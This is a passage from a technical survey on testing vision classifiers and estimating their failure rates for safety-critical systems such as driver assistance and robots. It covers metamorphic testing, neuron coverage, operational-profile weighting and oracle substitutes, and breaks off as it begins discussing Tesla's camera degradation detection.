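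Other methods compare the predictions of several networks. Christina Baek and colleagues found in 2022 that, where accuracy follows a straight line, the rate at which pairs of networks agree usually follows the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so engineers can find the line from unlabelled images and use it to estimate accuracy.

Embeddings can also help predict accuracy on edited images. Liu and colleagues took the embeddings of all the edited versions of an image and calculated the radius of the smallest ball that contains them. The radius is 0 if editing has no effect on the embedding and can be at most 1. Accuracy on the edited versions fell roughly linearly as the radius grew. A line fitted to half of the images predicted accuracy on the other half with small errors. Calculating the radius doesn't require labels, but fitting the line does, and the fit may not hold for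 other kinds of images.

All of these methods have trouble with mistakes that are confident, stable and shared. If a group of networks learned from data without electric scooters, they may all label scooter riders as pedestrians, with high scores and in every kind of weather. The label would then look right from the scores, the agreement between networks and the embeddings.

Wei and colleagues found signs of this pattern in images that a classifier got wrong before any alteration. The classifier repeated its wrong answer on 61% of the screen recaptures when at least three-quarters of the classifiers from other groups had given the same answer, and on 27% when no more than a quarter had. Some of the shared "mistakes" are probably errors in the original labels, and only a person looking at the images can tell which.

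## Searching for failures and measuring how much has been tested

A controlled test applies preselected alterations to existing images, so it can miss failures in conditions that nobody thought to include. Test teams therefore also search for new failures and measure how much of the intended range of conditions their tests have covered. If every image came from a sunny street, for example, a test without failures is little evidence that the classifier will work in other conditions.

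### Metamorphic testing

A search produces far more images than people can label, so testers need another way to recognise a mistake. In metamorphic testing, they change an image in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer, run the classifier on both versions, and check whether the output changed as it should.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TigAug*, did this with detectors that find traffic lights in a camera image and report their colour. Write m(i) for the detector's output on image i, and T for the change. Four of their changes imitate weather and glare (rain, snow, fog and lens flare), and three imitate camera problems (overexposure, underexposure and motion blur). None of these affects the lights themselves, so the output should stay the same:

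m(T(i)) = m(i).

Five other changes recolour, move, add, rotate or resize the lights. The output should then change in the same way as the image:

m(T(i)) = T(m(i)).

For example, the program can turn a red light green and flip it so that the lit bulb is in the right place. If the detector reported a red light there before, it should now report a green one. Saxena and colleagues' test of mirrored pictures had no such rule, so a model could be marked wrong for a correct answer.

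If the outputs break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, provided the tester is right about what the change does. However, both outputs can be wrong without breaking the rule. For example, a detector that always confuses red with green would pass, because it would report green before the colour swap and red after it.

Lu and colleagues started from labelled images, so they could also score the altered ones against correct labels. They used mean average precision, which reflects missed lights, false detections and how accurately the detector places each light. Across four detectors and two data sets, it fell by 39.8% on the altered images. Adding altered images to the training data raised it by 67.5%, roughly back to its original level (0.602 × 1.675 ≈ 1.01). This training covered the same kinds of change as the test, so the recovery is only weak evidence about how the detectors would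 handle other kinds. The researchers also judged 27.9% of the altered images unnatural, although they report that these had little effect on the detectors' performance.

### Setting the limit by what people can recognise

The rule that fog should not change a classifier's answer stops making sense once the fog is thick enough. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) sets the limit by experiment. If a change does not affect people's answers, it should not affect the classifier's either.

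The settings of an image-editing program make a poor scale for this, because the same increase in brightness can ruin a bright picture and improve a dark one. The researchers instead used

visual change = 1 − VIF,

where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing measure of how much of the original picture's information survives. They set the visual change to 0 if people can't see the alteration or if it improves the picture.

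About 2,000 people saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and said whether each one contained a car. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. For each of eight types of alteration, five people judged each of 1,000 altered images. The researchers sorted these images by the amount of visual change and found the point at which people became significantly less accurate than they were on the originals. They also measured consistency, and found the point at which people's answers matched those given for the originals less often than they did after barely visible changes.

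| Alteration | Limit for accuracy | Limit for consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

When image changes are within the accuracy limit, the classifier must be at least as accurate on the altered images as on the originals. When they are within the consistency limit, it must keep its answers as often as it does after barely visible changes. Testers can check the consistency requirement without labels.

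None of the 13 classifiers the researchers tested met these requirements with 95% confidence, but the test was so strict that a classifier that lost no accuracy would fail it 95% of the time. To pass, the estimated drop in accuracy plus 1.645 standard errors had to be zero or less. Under Gaussian noise, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.61. Its measured accuracy would have had to rise by about one point to pass. The rule for people was more lenient, because their limit was set where a drop became detectable, without requiring proof that there was no drop.

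The larger gaps are more informative. One CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under contrast changes that had no detectable effect on people's accuracy. Measuring consistency also revealed a weakness that was not visible from accuracy alone. Of seven CIFAR-10 networks tested with JPEG compression, one ranked second for accuracy, both on a fixed corruption benchmark and within the human limit, but last for how consistently it kept its answers.

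The limits apply only to pictures similar to those used in the experiment. For frost, the accuracy limit was 0.84 on ImageNet photographs but 0.61 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, so a carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with images from its own cameras. The requirement is also only a minimum, and it doesn't cover conditions where people fail, even though there may still be a pedestrian in the road.

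### Guided search in simulation

If a model handles most scenes correctly, testing it on random scenes wastes most of the effort. A guided search uses the results so far to choose the next scenes. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to models that interpret images from a camera inside a car. Such a model might report whether the driver is wearing a seat belt or whether there is a baby on board.

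Their program describes each scene by a list of features, such as the driver's pose, the position of the luggage and the lighting. It starts with random lists, renders an image from each, and asks the model about the image. The list provides the correct answers, so nobody has to label the images. Each scene's score is the weighted share of features that the model gets right. The program favours scenes with low scores and scenes that differ from earlier ones. It then makes new scenes by changing single features or combining two lists, and excludes impossible results, such as a suitcase and a child in the same place. It repeats this process until the testing budget runs out.

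Sorokin and colleagues tested an industrial prototype and several general-purpose models. The search produced up to 10 times the failure rate of random scene generation and up to 3.6 times the coverage. The testers choose the score threshold that defines a failure. A model that gets eight of ten equally weighted features right scores 0.8, which is a failure at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.7.

A search can also concentrate on some kinds of failure and miss others. Many search programs use Pareto optimisation, which favours scenes that no other scene beats on one goal without doing worse on another. For example, if the goals are a small distance to a pedestrian and a high speed, a collision at 10 km/h beats one at 5 km/h, and the program may discard the slower collisions even if they have a different cause. *Can Search Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure Revealing*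 argues that Pareto optimisation is a poor way to map all the failing scenes, and supports this with tests on an automated parking system and a digit classifier.

### Neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests have run, but a single input can run all of a neural network's code. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead, the units that compute a network's hidden values:

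neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input / all neurons.

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which coverage falls from 4/6 to 1/6 when the threshold rises from 0 to 0.75.

A few inputs can also reach 100%, so researchers have proposed stricter measures. One divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts modified condition/decision coverage, which aviation guidance uses for the most critical software. Suppose a program brakes if (A or B) and C. For each of the three conditions, testers need a pair of tests that differ only in that condition and lead to different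 decisions, and four tests are enough to supply all three pairs.

Sun and colleagues' version treats a neuron a in one layer as the condition and a neuron b in the next layer as the decision. A neuron is on if its value before ReLU is positive and off if it is negative. Two inputs give sign-sign coverage of the pair (a, b) if a and b both switch between on and off from one input to the other, and no other neuron in a's layer switches.

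The paper's example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden layers of three neurons:

a1 = 4·x1 + x2, a2 = −2·x2, a3 = x2 − x1,

b1 = 2·a1 − 7·a2 + a3, b2 = 3·a1 + 6·a2 − 5·a3, b3 = −a1 + 4·a2 + 9·a3.

Each a passes through ReLU before it enters the second line. The table gives the values before ReLU for three inputs.

| Input (x1, x2) | a1 | a2 | a3 | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
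| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 | 12 | 8 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 8 |
| (0.1, −0.01) | 0.39 | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.64 | 1.29 | −0.31 |

The first two inputs together turn on every neuron at least once, so neuron coverage is 100%. But all three first-layer neurons switch between these inputs, so none of the nine pairs is covered. Between the first and third inputs, a1 is the only first-layer neuron that switches, and b1 and b3 switch as well. This covers two of the nine pairs, (a1, b1) and (a1, b3).

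### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Neuron coverage is useful for safety only if test sets with higher coverage reveal more faults. Most studies of this have counted successful adversarial attacks as faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues modified two standard attacks to also raise neuron coverage, and built 2,095 sets of test inputs. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and successful attacks, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

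Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, retrained networks on test inputs with different levels of coverage. Higher coverage did not consistently improve accuracy under attack. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that earlier work looked more promising because it probably found faults mainly through adversarial attacks, not through high coverage, since adversarial examples exist almost everywhere in the space that these measures divide up.

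However, attacks are a poor substitute for ordinary mistakes. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) grouped similar misclassified test images and counted each group as one fault. To check whether the groups had different causes, the researchers retrained a network on most of one group at a time. Its accuracy on the rest of that group rose from zero to 67% on average, compared with 28% on the other groups, so the causes seem to be partly separate.

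The researchers then drew random sets of 100 to 1,000 images and compared each set's coverage with the number of faults it revealed. For four of the networks and five set sizes, the correlation between neuron coverage and faults was statistically significant in only 2 of 20 cases. A measure of how varied the images were, which does not use the network's neurons, did better, but its correlations were still weak, between 0.25 and 0.39.

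One reply from supporters of coverage is that coverage-guided tests find different faults than gradient-based attacks do. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which repeated and extended Yan and colleagues' work, found that retraining on gradient-based attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-guided methods had found.

The other response has been to propose a better measure. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) introduced NLC, which measures how much the neurons in each layer vary, separately and together, and reported that it correlates strongly with a test set's ability to reveal faults. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC can fall when testers add tests. For example, if a neuron's outputs are 10 and −10, their variance is 100, but adding outputs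 of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's designers had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed the score by up to 10.42%.

Kim and colleagues also question the evidence for the correlation, because it rests on the assumption that certain test sets were better than others. One set assumed to be weak contained images with small perturbations that left the network's answers unchanged. When they planted typical developer mistakes in 101 networks, a set of this kind exposed 46 of them, while the ordinary test set, assumed to be stronger, exposed 44.

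Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, ran a more careful comparison on language models. They altered the same texts in two ways, one that caused errors and one that did not, and added each altered set to the originals. Both sets raised coverage, but the one with errors raised it by only about 0.3 percentage points more on average, so nearly all of the increase came from adding new inputs rather than from errors. Coverage was better at reflecting the variety of a test set, doing so in 26 of 33 settings. It may therefore help a team notice that its tests are too similar, but a high score is not good evidence that few faults remain.

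### Coverage of the operational design domain

Teams also measure coverage of the operational design domain by listing the conditions that matter and checking which combinations the tests contain. If cyclists in snow are missing, engineers know to collect pictures of them, whereas they can't tell what to collect from knowing that the tests never activated a particular neuron.

Suppose a team chooses four factors with four values each:

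- weather: clear, rain, snow or fog,
- light: day, dusk, lit street or darkness,
- distance: four ranges,
- object: pedestrian, cyclist, car or lorry.

Four factors with four values each give 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 combinations. At 100 images per combination, the team needs 25,600 images, which is feasible. But each extra factor with four values multiplies the total by four. Adding six more, including road surface and camera condition, gives 4^10, or about a million combinations, which would require more than 100 million images.

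Pairwise coverage reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every pair of values occurs together in at least one test. The original four factors form six pairs, each with 16 pairs of values, for a total of 96. Each test covers six of these, so the team needs at least 16 tests, and 16 are enough if the team chooses them carefully.

The 16 pairwise tests include every pair of fog, darkness and a pedestrian, but they may never include all three together. They cover only 64 of the 256 possible combinations of values for three factors, and covering all 256 takes at least 64 tests. A team can reasonably use pairwise tests for most factors and test every combination of the few that it expects to be dangerous together.

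One weakness of this approach is that the list of factors may be incomplete. If nobody lists electric scooters, coverage can reach 100% without any pictures of them. Kim and colleagues describe an alternative in which a generative model learns the factors from images, and testers measure which combinations of factors their tests contain. Kim and colleagues report that this measure correlates strongly with finding faults. But the learned factors may not correspond to anything an engineer can name, and they can't include objects missing from the data.

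Full coverage shows that the tests included every combination, but the classifier may still have got some of them wrong. One picture taken in thin fog is enough to cover the "fog" category, although the classifier may fail in thicker fog.

### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

The failure probability per input weights each mistake by how often the input occurs in use. A guided search chooses inputs because they are likely to fail, however rare they are, so their failure rate can be far higher or lower than the rate in use.

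Suppose a search tries 1,000 scenes and finds 200 failures, all in dense fog at night, which makes up 0.01% of driving. Even if the classifier fails on every input in those conditions, this adds only 0.0001 to its overall failure probability. Another search finds only 10 failures, all in daytime rain, which makes up 10% of driving. If the classifier fails on 5% of inputs there, this adds 0.005, or 50 times as much.

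The count also depends on how long the search runs and on how testers treat near-duplicates, since moving a suitcase by a centimetre may turn one failure into two without revealing anything new. A search that finds no failures doesn't give a failure rate either, because its scenes are not independent draws from the operational profile. The random scenes in Sorokin and colleagues' comparison have a similar problem, because picking features at random does not reproduce how often they occur in real cars.

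Failures found by search are most useful as a list of situations to investigate. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) recommends grouping similar failing images and asking engineers to judge each group. The engineers may accept a failure because the situation is very unlikely, or because the mistake is harmless, as when a vehicle mistakes sand for a rock and makes a slight detour. Judging that a situation is very unlikely requires an estimate of how often it occurs, which the search can't provide.

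## Converting test results into a failure rate for the operating conditions

A list of failures becomes a failure rate once engineers know how often each situation occurs in use. The usual method is to divide the input space into regions, measure how often the classifier fails in each one, and weight each region by how often it occurs:

estimated failure probability = Σ wᵢ × (failures in region i / tests in region i),

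where wᵢ is the probability that an input in use falls in region i. The earlier day and night example used this formula with two regions. Every region needs tests, and the failure rate inside a region must be the same in use as in testing. Smaller regions make the second condition easier to meet and the first one harder.

### A simulated robot in new conditions

*Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (O'Brien, Goble and colleagues, 2019) applied the formula to a simulated robot. A small neural network moved the robot 5 inches forwards or backwards every second. The network was a controller, not a classifier, and was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards and penalties. The robot had to reach a goal up to 50 inches away without hitting an obstacle that crossed its path. Three numbers described each scenario: the obstacle's speed,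 when it started moving, and the distance to the goal.

The researchers ran 100,000 scenarios, with all values of the three numbers equally likely. The robot succeeded in 90.35% of them, failed harmlessly in 4.18% and hit the obstacle in 5.47%. They define the network's "dependability" as its probability of success under stated conditions, and they calculate the probability of each kind of failure separately because the consequences differ.

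The failures were concentrated in small parts of the three ranges. All the harmless failures involved obstacles moving at 0.80 inches per second or less, because the network had learned to wait for the obstacle to pass and ran out of time. All the collisions involved goals at least 38.47 inches away. The researchers divided each range into ten parts, giving 1,000 regions with about 100 scenarios each. They then predicted the three rates for four new sets of conditions and checked each prediction with another 100,000 scenarios.

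| Conditions | Obstacle speed, inches per second | Distance to goal, inches |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Evenly spread from 0 to 10 | Evenly spread from 0 to 50 |
| New conditions 1 | Evenly spread from 0 to 10 | Evenly spread from 0 to 30 |
| New conditions 2 | Evenly spread from 0 to 10 | Evenly spread from 30 to 50 |
| New conditions 3 | Bell curve centred on 3 | Evenly spread from 30 to 50 |
| New conditions 4 | Bell curve centred on 3 | Bell curve centred on 35 |

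All 12 predictions were within two percentage points of the observed rates. The predicted collision rates for the first two conditions can be roughly inferred from the test results. Conditions 1 contain no goals beyond 30 inches, so the prediction is zero. Conditions 2 correspond to the 40% of the tests in which all the collisions happened, so the prediction is about 5.47% / 0.4 = 13.7%. Using the overall test result would have given a prediction of 5.47% for both.

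The predictions were less accurate for the bell curves in conditions 3 and 4, because the scenarios inside each region were not spread as evenly as they were in testing. For example, the simulation replaced negative speeds with zero, so the obstacle never moved in about 42% of the scenarios in the slowest speed band. In conditions 1 and 2, the spread matched testing, so only chance separated the prediction from the result. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using smaller regions, but each region would then contain fewer tests. If a robot spent all its time in one region with 100 tests, the other 99,900 would be irrelevant, and 100 tests without a failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 3%.

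The researchers also used the pattern of collisions to prevent most of them. They added a "safety function", a simple rule outside the network that kept the network from receiving any goal beyond 37.97 inches. The robot kept moving after reaching its goal, so it could still get to the real one. In 100,000 new scenarios under the testing conditions, the collision rate fell from 5.47% to 0.007%, a factor of more than 700. Successes rose to 95.19% and harmless failures slightly to 4.81%. The new collision rate is based on seven collisions, so the true factor could be from about 400 to 2,000. The factor could also differ in other conditions, and seven collisions are too few to predict how.

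### Pedestrians in camera images

The robot study assumed that three known numbers captured everything important about a scenario, apart from some simulated sensor noise. No short list describes a street scene so completely. In *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains* (2021), O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues therefore looked for the few features that reveal most about where a detector fails. They tested a standard object detector on pedestrians in the Berkeley Deep Drive data set, a collection of images from roads across the United States.

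Their method scores each feature by how much information it gives about whether the detector misses a pedestrian, minus how much it overlaps with the features already chosen. They chose how many features to keep by repeatedly splitting the test data in half and predicting the miss rate in one half from the other. Using three features gave the smallest average error, 0.63 percentage points. These were the brightness of the image (in ten levels), whether the pedestrian was in the road, and the type of scene (city street, residential street or highway). Together they define 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 regions. The researchers assumed that the detector would miss every pedestrian in any region without tests.

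They used 10,000 images to measure the miss rates and took four new operating conditions from the other 70,000: day or night, with small or large groups of pedestrians. The share of pedestrians that the detector found ranged from 47% to 87%. The predictions were off by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points for pedestrians outside the road and 2 to 5 points for those in it, apart from one condition that contained a single image. All the predictions for pedestrians in the road were too pessimistic. The test set had only 484 such pedestrians, compared with 11,169 elsewhere, so more of their regions had no tests and were counted as certain failures.

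Calculating the weights was easier in this experiment than it would be in practice, because the researchers could count labelled pedestrians in the new images, including those the detector had missed. A developer with unlabelled images does not know how many people the detector missed in the dark.

The method was less accurate on two data sets from other cameras, where the predictions were typically off by about 10 points. The detector found more pedestrians than predicted in JAAD (videos from North America and Europe) and fewer than predicted in Cityscapes (images from German cities). Reweighting could not correct for the change of camera, because none of the 60 regions described it. The Cityscapes error is more worrying, because a safety case would have relied on a detection rate that the detector did not achieve.

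### Estimating the operational profile

Estimating the weights often takes less work than measuring the failure rates, because it can need little or no labelling. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a network tested in Palo Alto and used in Seattle, where weather records would show how often to expect rain. Engineers can also use records from earlier products, simulations and expert judgement, or update the weights from the inputs that arrive in use.

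Records usually cover one factor at a time, but the formula requires the probability of each combination. For JAAD, O'Brien and colleagues measured the share of each scene type in a sample of 100 images and multiplied it by the share of each brightness level. This is correct only if scene type and brightness are independent. Suppose that 30% of driving is at night and 5% is in fog. Multiplying gives 1.5% for foggy nights. If 10% of night driving is in fog, the true figure is 3%, twice the estimate for what may be the most dangerous condition.

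The effect of an error in the weights depends on how much the failure rates differ. If the error rate is 1% by day and 8% at night, overestimating the share of night driving by five percentage points raises the estimated failure rate by 0.35 percentage points. If both rates were 1%, the same mistake would have no effect.

### A model with 62,500 cells

Broad regions such as "dark city street" contain very different images. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use much smaller ones. Their model, which extends an earlier version by Zhao and colleagues, combines the operational profile with random sampling around inputs. In the main example, each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and the class could stand for the colour of a traffic light. The model has four steps:

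1. **Divide the square into cells.** The smallest distance between two collected points with different labels was 0.004013. The researchers therefore made the cells 0.004 wide, which gave 250 × 250 = 62,500 of them. They assume that all the points in a cell have the same correct label.
2. **Estimate the operational profile.** Kernel density estimation places a smooth hill over each collected point and averages the hills. The height at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, gives the cell's weight.
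3. **Measure failure within each cell.** The researchers draw random points from the cell and count how often the classifier's answer differs from the cell's correct label.
4. **Add up the results.** They multiply each cell's failure rate by its weight and add the products. They also combine the uncertainties to calculate an upper limit.

The first two steps depend heavily on the data. In the first step, the smallest distance between differently labelled points can only shrink as the dataset grows, so cells sized for the current data may later be too large. Dong and colleagues recommend monitoring this distance and redrawing the cells when it changes. In the second step, the hills had a width of 0.2, or 50 cells, so the estimated profile can't show a cluster of inputs only a few cells across.

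The table gives the results for the main example and for two other artificial data sets. The third column shows what the model would give if every cell were equally likely.

| Data set | Test error | Equal weights | Estimated failure probability | Upper limit (97.5% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
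| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

The upper limits are very close to the estimates. The published table has a column for the variance of each estimate, with the value 0.000004 for the main example. The published upper limit is consistent with this number only if it is a standard deviation, the square root of the variance: 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.000004 = 0.004899. If it were a variance, the standard deviation would be 0.002 and the upper limit would be about 0.88%, not 0.49%. The other two rows show the same pattern.

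### Why the estimate is lower than the test error

In the main example, the estimated failure probability is less than a third of the test error. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's robustness, since small changes to a point rarely change its label. They say the estimate is higher than the figure for equal weights because both mistakes and inputs are most common near the boundary between the classes, in the middle of the square.

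The second explanation is convincing, but the first is not. The model assumes that the data come from the operational profile. If the test points do too, the test error is an unbiased estimate of the same failure probability, so the model's estimate and the test error should differ only by chance. With 500 test points, a classifier with a true failure probability of 0.49% would show a test error of 1.8% or more only about once in a thousand tests. Robustness doesn't explain the difference, because a robust classifier can be wrong about a point and everything around it.

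A more likely cause is how the model assigns the correct label to each cell. A cell that contains a collected point gets that point's label, but most cells may be empty. Even 10,000 collected points would leave at least 84% of the 62,500 cells without one. For an empty cell, the model runs the classifier on random points in the cell and uses the majority label. If the classifier is wrong throughout the cell, the majority label is also wrong, and the model records no failures.

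Suppose the true boundary between two classes is a vertical line at 0.5, the classifier places it at 0.518, and all inputs are equally likely. The classifier is wrong about every point between the two lines, so its failure probability is 1.8%. The strip between the lines is four and a half cells wide. If all the cells in it are empty, the model estimates zero failures in the first four columns, because the classifier gives the same answer throughout each cell. Its answers differ only within the cells of the fifth column, which its boundary cuts in half. The model's estimate is therefore half of that column's 0.4% share of the inputs, or 0.2%, a ninth of the true value.

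Apart from sampling error, the recorded failure rate in an empty cell is never higher than the true one. It is 1 minus the share of the most common answer, and the correct answer can't have a larger share than that. Recorded rates may also be too low in labelled cells, because the collected points in the main example are the classifier's training set, on which its error is only 0.05%. Separate results for empty and labelled cells would show how much of the gap each cause explains.

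Dong and colleagues justify the vote by assuming that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. This is enough to make the majority right with two classes but not with ten, since a classifier could then beat random guessing by labelling 20% of a cell's points correctly and still give the other 80% the same wrong label. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is strong if there are regions where the classifier performs very badly, and suggest finding such regions or paying people to label them. Misclassified test points are an obvious place to start, because if the classifier gives the same wrong answer to most of the cell around one of them, the assumption is false there.

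The narrow upper limits don't allow for wrong labels. To calculate them, the researchers also assume that the errors in different cells are independent, although neighbouring cells share the same hills in the estimated profile, so their weights tend to be too high or too low together. They concede that this assumption is hard to justify and make it mainly to keep the mathematics manageable.

### Substitutes for correct labels

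Software testers call a source of correct answers an oracle, and the lack of one affects every attempt to measure failures on new inputs. Guerriero measured how far two automatic substitutes for an oracle distort the result in *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem*. The experiment used a network that reads handwritten digits, with five runs of 20,000 test images each, and the true labels were available for comparison.

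The first substitute was a majority vote among three networks, including the one under test. The second was a set of rules for flagging suspicious answers. Some of the rules were written by hand, and others were learned from the training data and the network's scores on labelled images.

| Source of correct answers | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| True labels | 4.0% |
| Vote among three networks | 1.4% |
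| Rules | 7.7% |

The vote missed nearly two-thirds of the failures, because the networks often made the same mistake. A vote within one cell by a single classifier is likely to miss more, because there is no second network that could give a different answer. The rules almost doubled the estimated error rate by flagging correct answers. Guerriero prefers the rules, because underestimating reliability is safer than overestimating it. However, the hand-written rules used whether a digit was below 5, which was known from how the testers had sorted the images and would not be available to a system in use.

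Zhao and colleagues suggest another cautious choice, which is to evaluate only the most probable cells, covering for example 99% of the operational profile, and assume that the classifier always fails in the rest. But the remaining 1% then adds one percentage point to the estimate, 50 times the limit of 0.02% in the earlier zero-failure example.

People can also label a small sample from the real operating conditions, and weighting makes this more efficient. Suppose a team has 100,000 unlabelled images, of which 2% have low scores. It labels 500 of the low-scoring images and finds 100 mistakes, then labels 500 of the others and finds one. The raw error rate is about 10%, but the weighted estimate is

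0.02 × (100/500) + 0.98 × (1/500) = 0.4% + 0.2% = 0.6%.

Antonio Guerriero, Roberto Pietrantuono and Stefano Russo proposed a method of this general kind in 2021. It picks images the classifier is likely to get wrong but still gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy. In the example, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the confident answers. One mistake in 500 is compatible with a true error rate of about 1%, which would raise the total to 1.4%.

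### Extending the model to images

Dividing the input space into cells is impossible for images, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore train a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers (8 for MNIST's digits and 16 for CIFAR-10) and reconstruct the image from that list. Kernel density estimation on these lists gives each image a weight.

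The failure rates still come from the pixels. The researchers pick k images at random and estimate how often random noise around each one causes a wrong answer, using multilevel splitting to find rare mistakes. The final estimate is a weighted average:

estimated failure probability = Σ wᵢλᵢ / Σ wᵢ, summed over the k images,

where λᵢ is the failure rate around image i and wᵢ is its weight.

This adds the assumptions that the compressed lists preserve whatever determines how often an image occurs, and that the selected images represent all the inputs the classifier will receive. The researchers also assume that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of images, so they ignore errors in the weights and in the individual failure rates. Some of those rates are extremely small. For one digit, the estimated chance of a mistake was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹, too low to check by direct sampling.

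The weights may also count common images twice. In the two-dimensional example, the cells cover the square evenly, so each one needs a weight. But if the images already come from the operational profile, which is an assumption of the model, common kinds of image will appear more often in the sample without any weighting. Suppose a common kind makes up 90% of inputs and the classifier fails on 1% of them, while a rare kind makes up the other 10% and the classifier fails on 10% of them. The true failure probability is 1.9%, and a plain average over a random sample would be close to that. Weighting the sampled images again by 0.9 and 0.1 gives (0.81 × 1% + 0.01 × 10%) / 0.82, or about 1.1%.

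Published estimates vary widely. The earlier version of Zhao and colleagues' model divided the space of compressed lists into cells and evaluated only the most probable cells.

| Network | Test error | Estimate, earlier version | Estimate, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 3.65% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | – | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.5% | 23.4% | 31.5% |
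| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.3% | – | 9.7% |

For ordinary training on MNIST, the two versions differ by a factor of 77, although the test error was the same in both studies. The revised estimate is also about 50 times lower than the test error, even though it includes noise that should make the task harder. Double weighting could partly explain this, and so could the choice of images. The revised estimate used 70,000 images, the size of the whole MNIST set, which includes the 60,000 images used for training.

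The model is more useful for comparing networks. It estimated a lower failure probability with adversarial training on both data sets, although the test error on CIFAR-10 was higher with adversarial training. The comparison applies only to the noise level in the experiment, which let each CIFAR-10 pixel value change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Underwater and ground vehicles

Dong and colleagues also applied the model to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment and returns to a docking cage. Its detector had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the cage. Each image had 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 values, which the autoencoder compressed to 8. The reconstructed images kept the main features of the objects but blurred the background.

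Adversarial training lowered the detector's mean average precision from 0.917 to 0.854 on the test images, but it also lowered the estimated failure probability. The profile was fairly flat, so weighting the images made little difference. The researchers had filtered out images with more than one object, so the estimate doesn't cover crowded scenes. It also covers only labelling errors. The researchers leave to future work the cases where a detector names an object correctly but puts it in the wrong place or recognises it too late.

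They next tested a real ground vehicle that recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced its detector's average precision from 0.988 to 0.801, and from 0.990 to 0.520 for the one-way sign. The model's estimates suggested that the training had made the detector less reliable overall, because the loss of ordinary accuracy outweighed the gain in robustness.

Another case study applied the model to CORONET, a tool that uses 11 inputs to help doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The model's estimate closely matched the result of a simpler method that used 100,000 plain random samples. This supports the model's arithmetic, but it can't show whether the assumed noise resembles the variation among real patients.

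### Regions learned from the network

Engineers may not know which features of a scene matter, or may lack records of how often they occur. A later method, from O'Brien's doctoral dissertation *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (2022), replaces the named features with the network's embedding of each image. A decision tree uses labelled test images to divide the embedding space into regions with similar outcomes, such as missed pedestrians or false alarms. The share of unlabelled images from the new operating conditions that fall in each region then sets that region's weight in the estimated failure rate. O'Brien tested the method on images of pedestrians, skin cancer and animals, with three network designs.

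This approach needs neither a list of features nor labels for the new images, but it still requires the failure rate inside each region to stay the same. The electric scooters in the earlier example could break that condition without anyone noticing if the network's embeddings place scooter riders close to pedestrians.

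## Evidence from deployed systems and runtime monitors

Records from systems in service can show whether failure rates in use match those measured in testing, and they include conditions that no tester thought of. But they are incomplete, because people usually file a report only after something has gone wrong.

### Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. It relies entirely on cameras, because Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. During that transition, the company added a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to recognise when glare or fog has spoiled the camera images and warn the driver.

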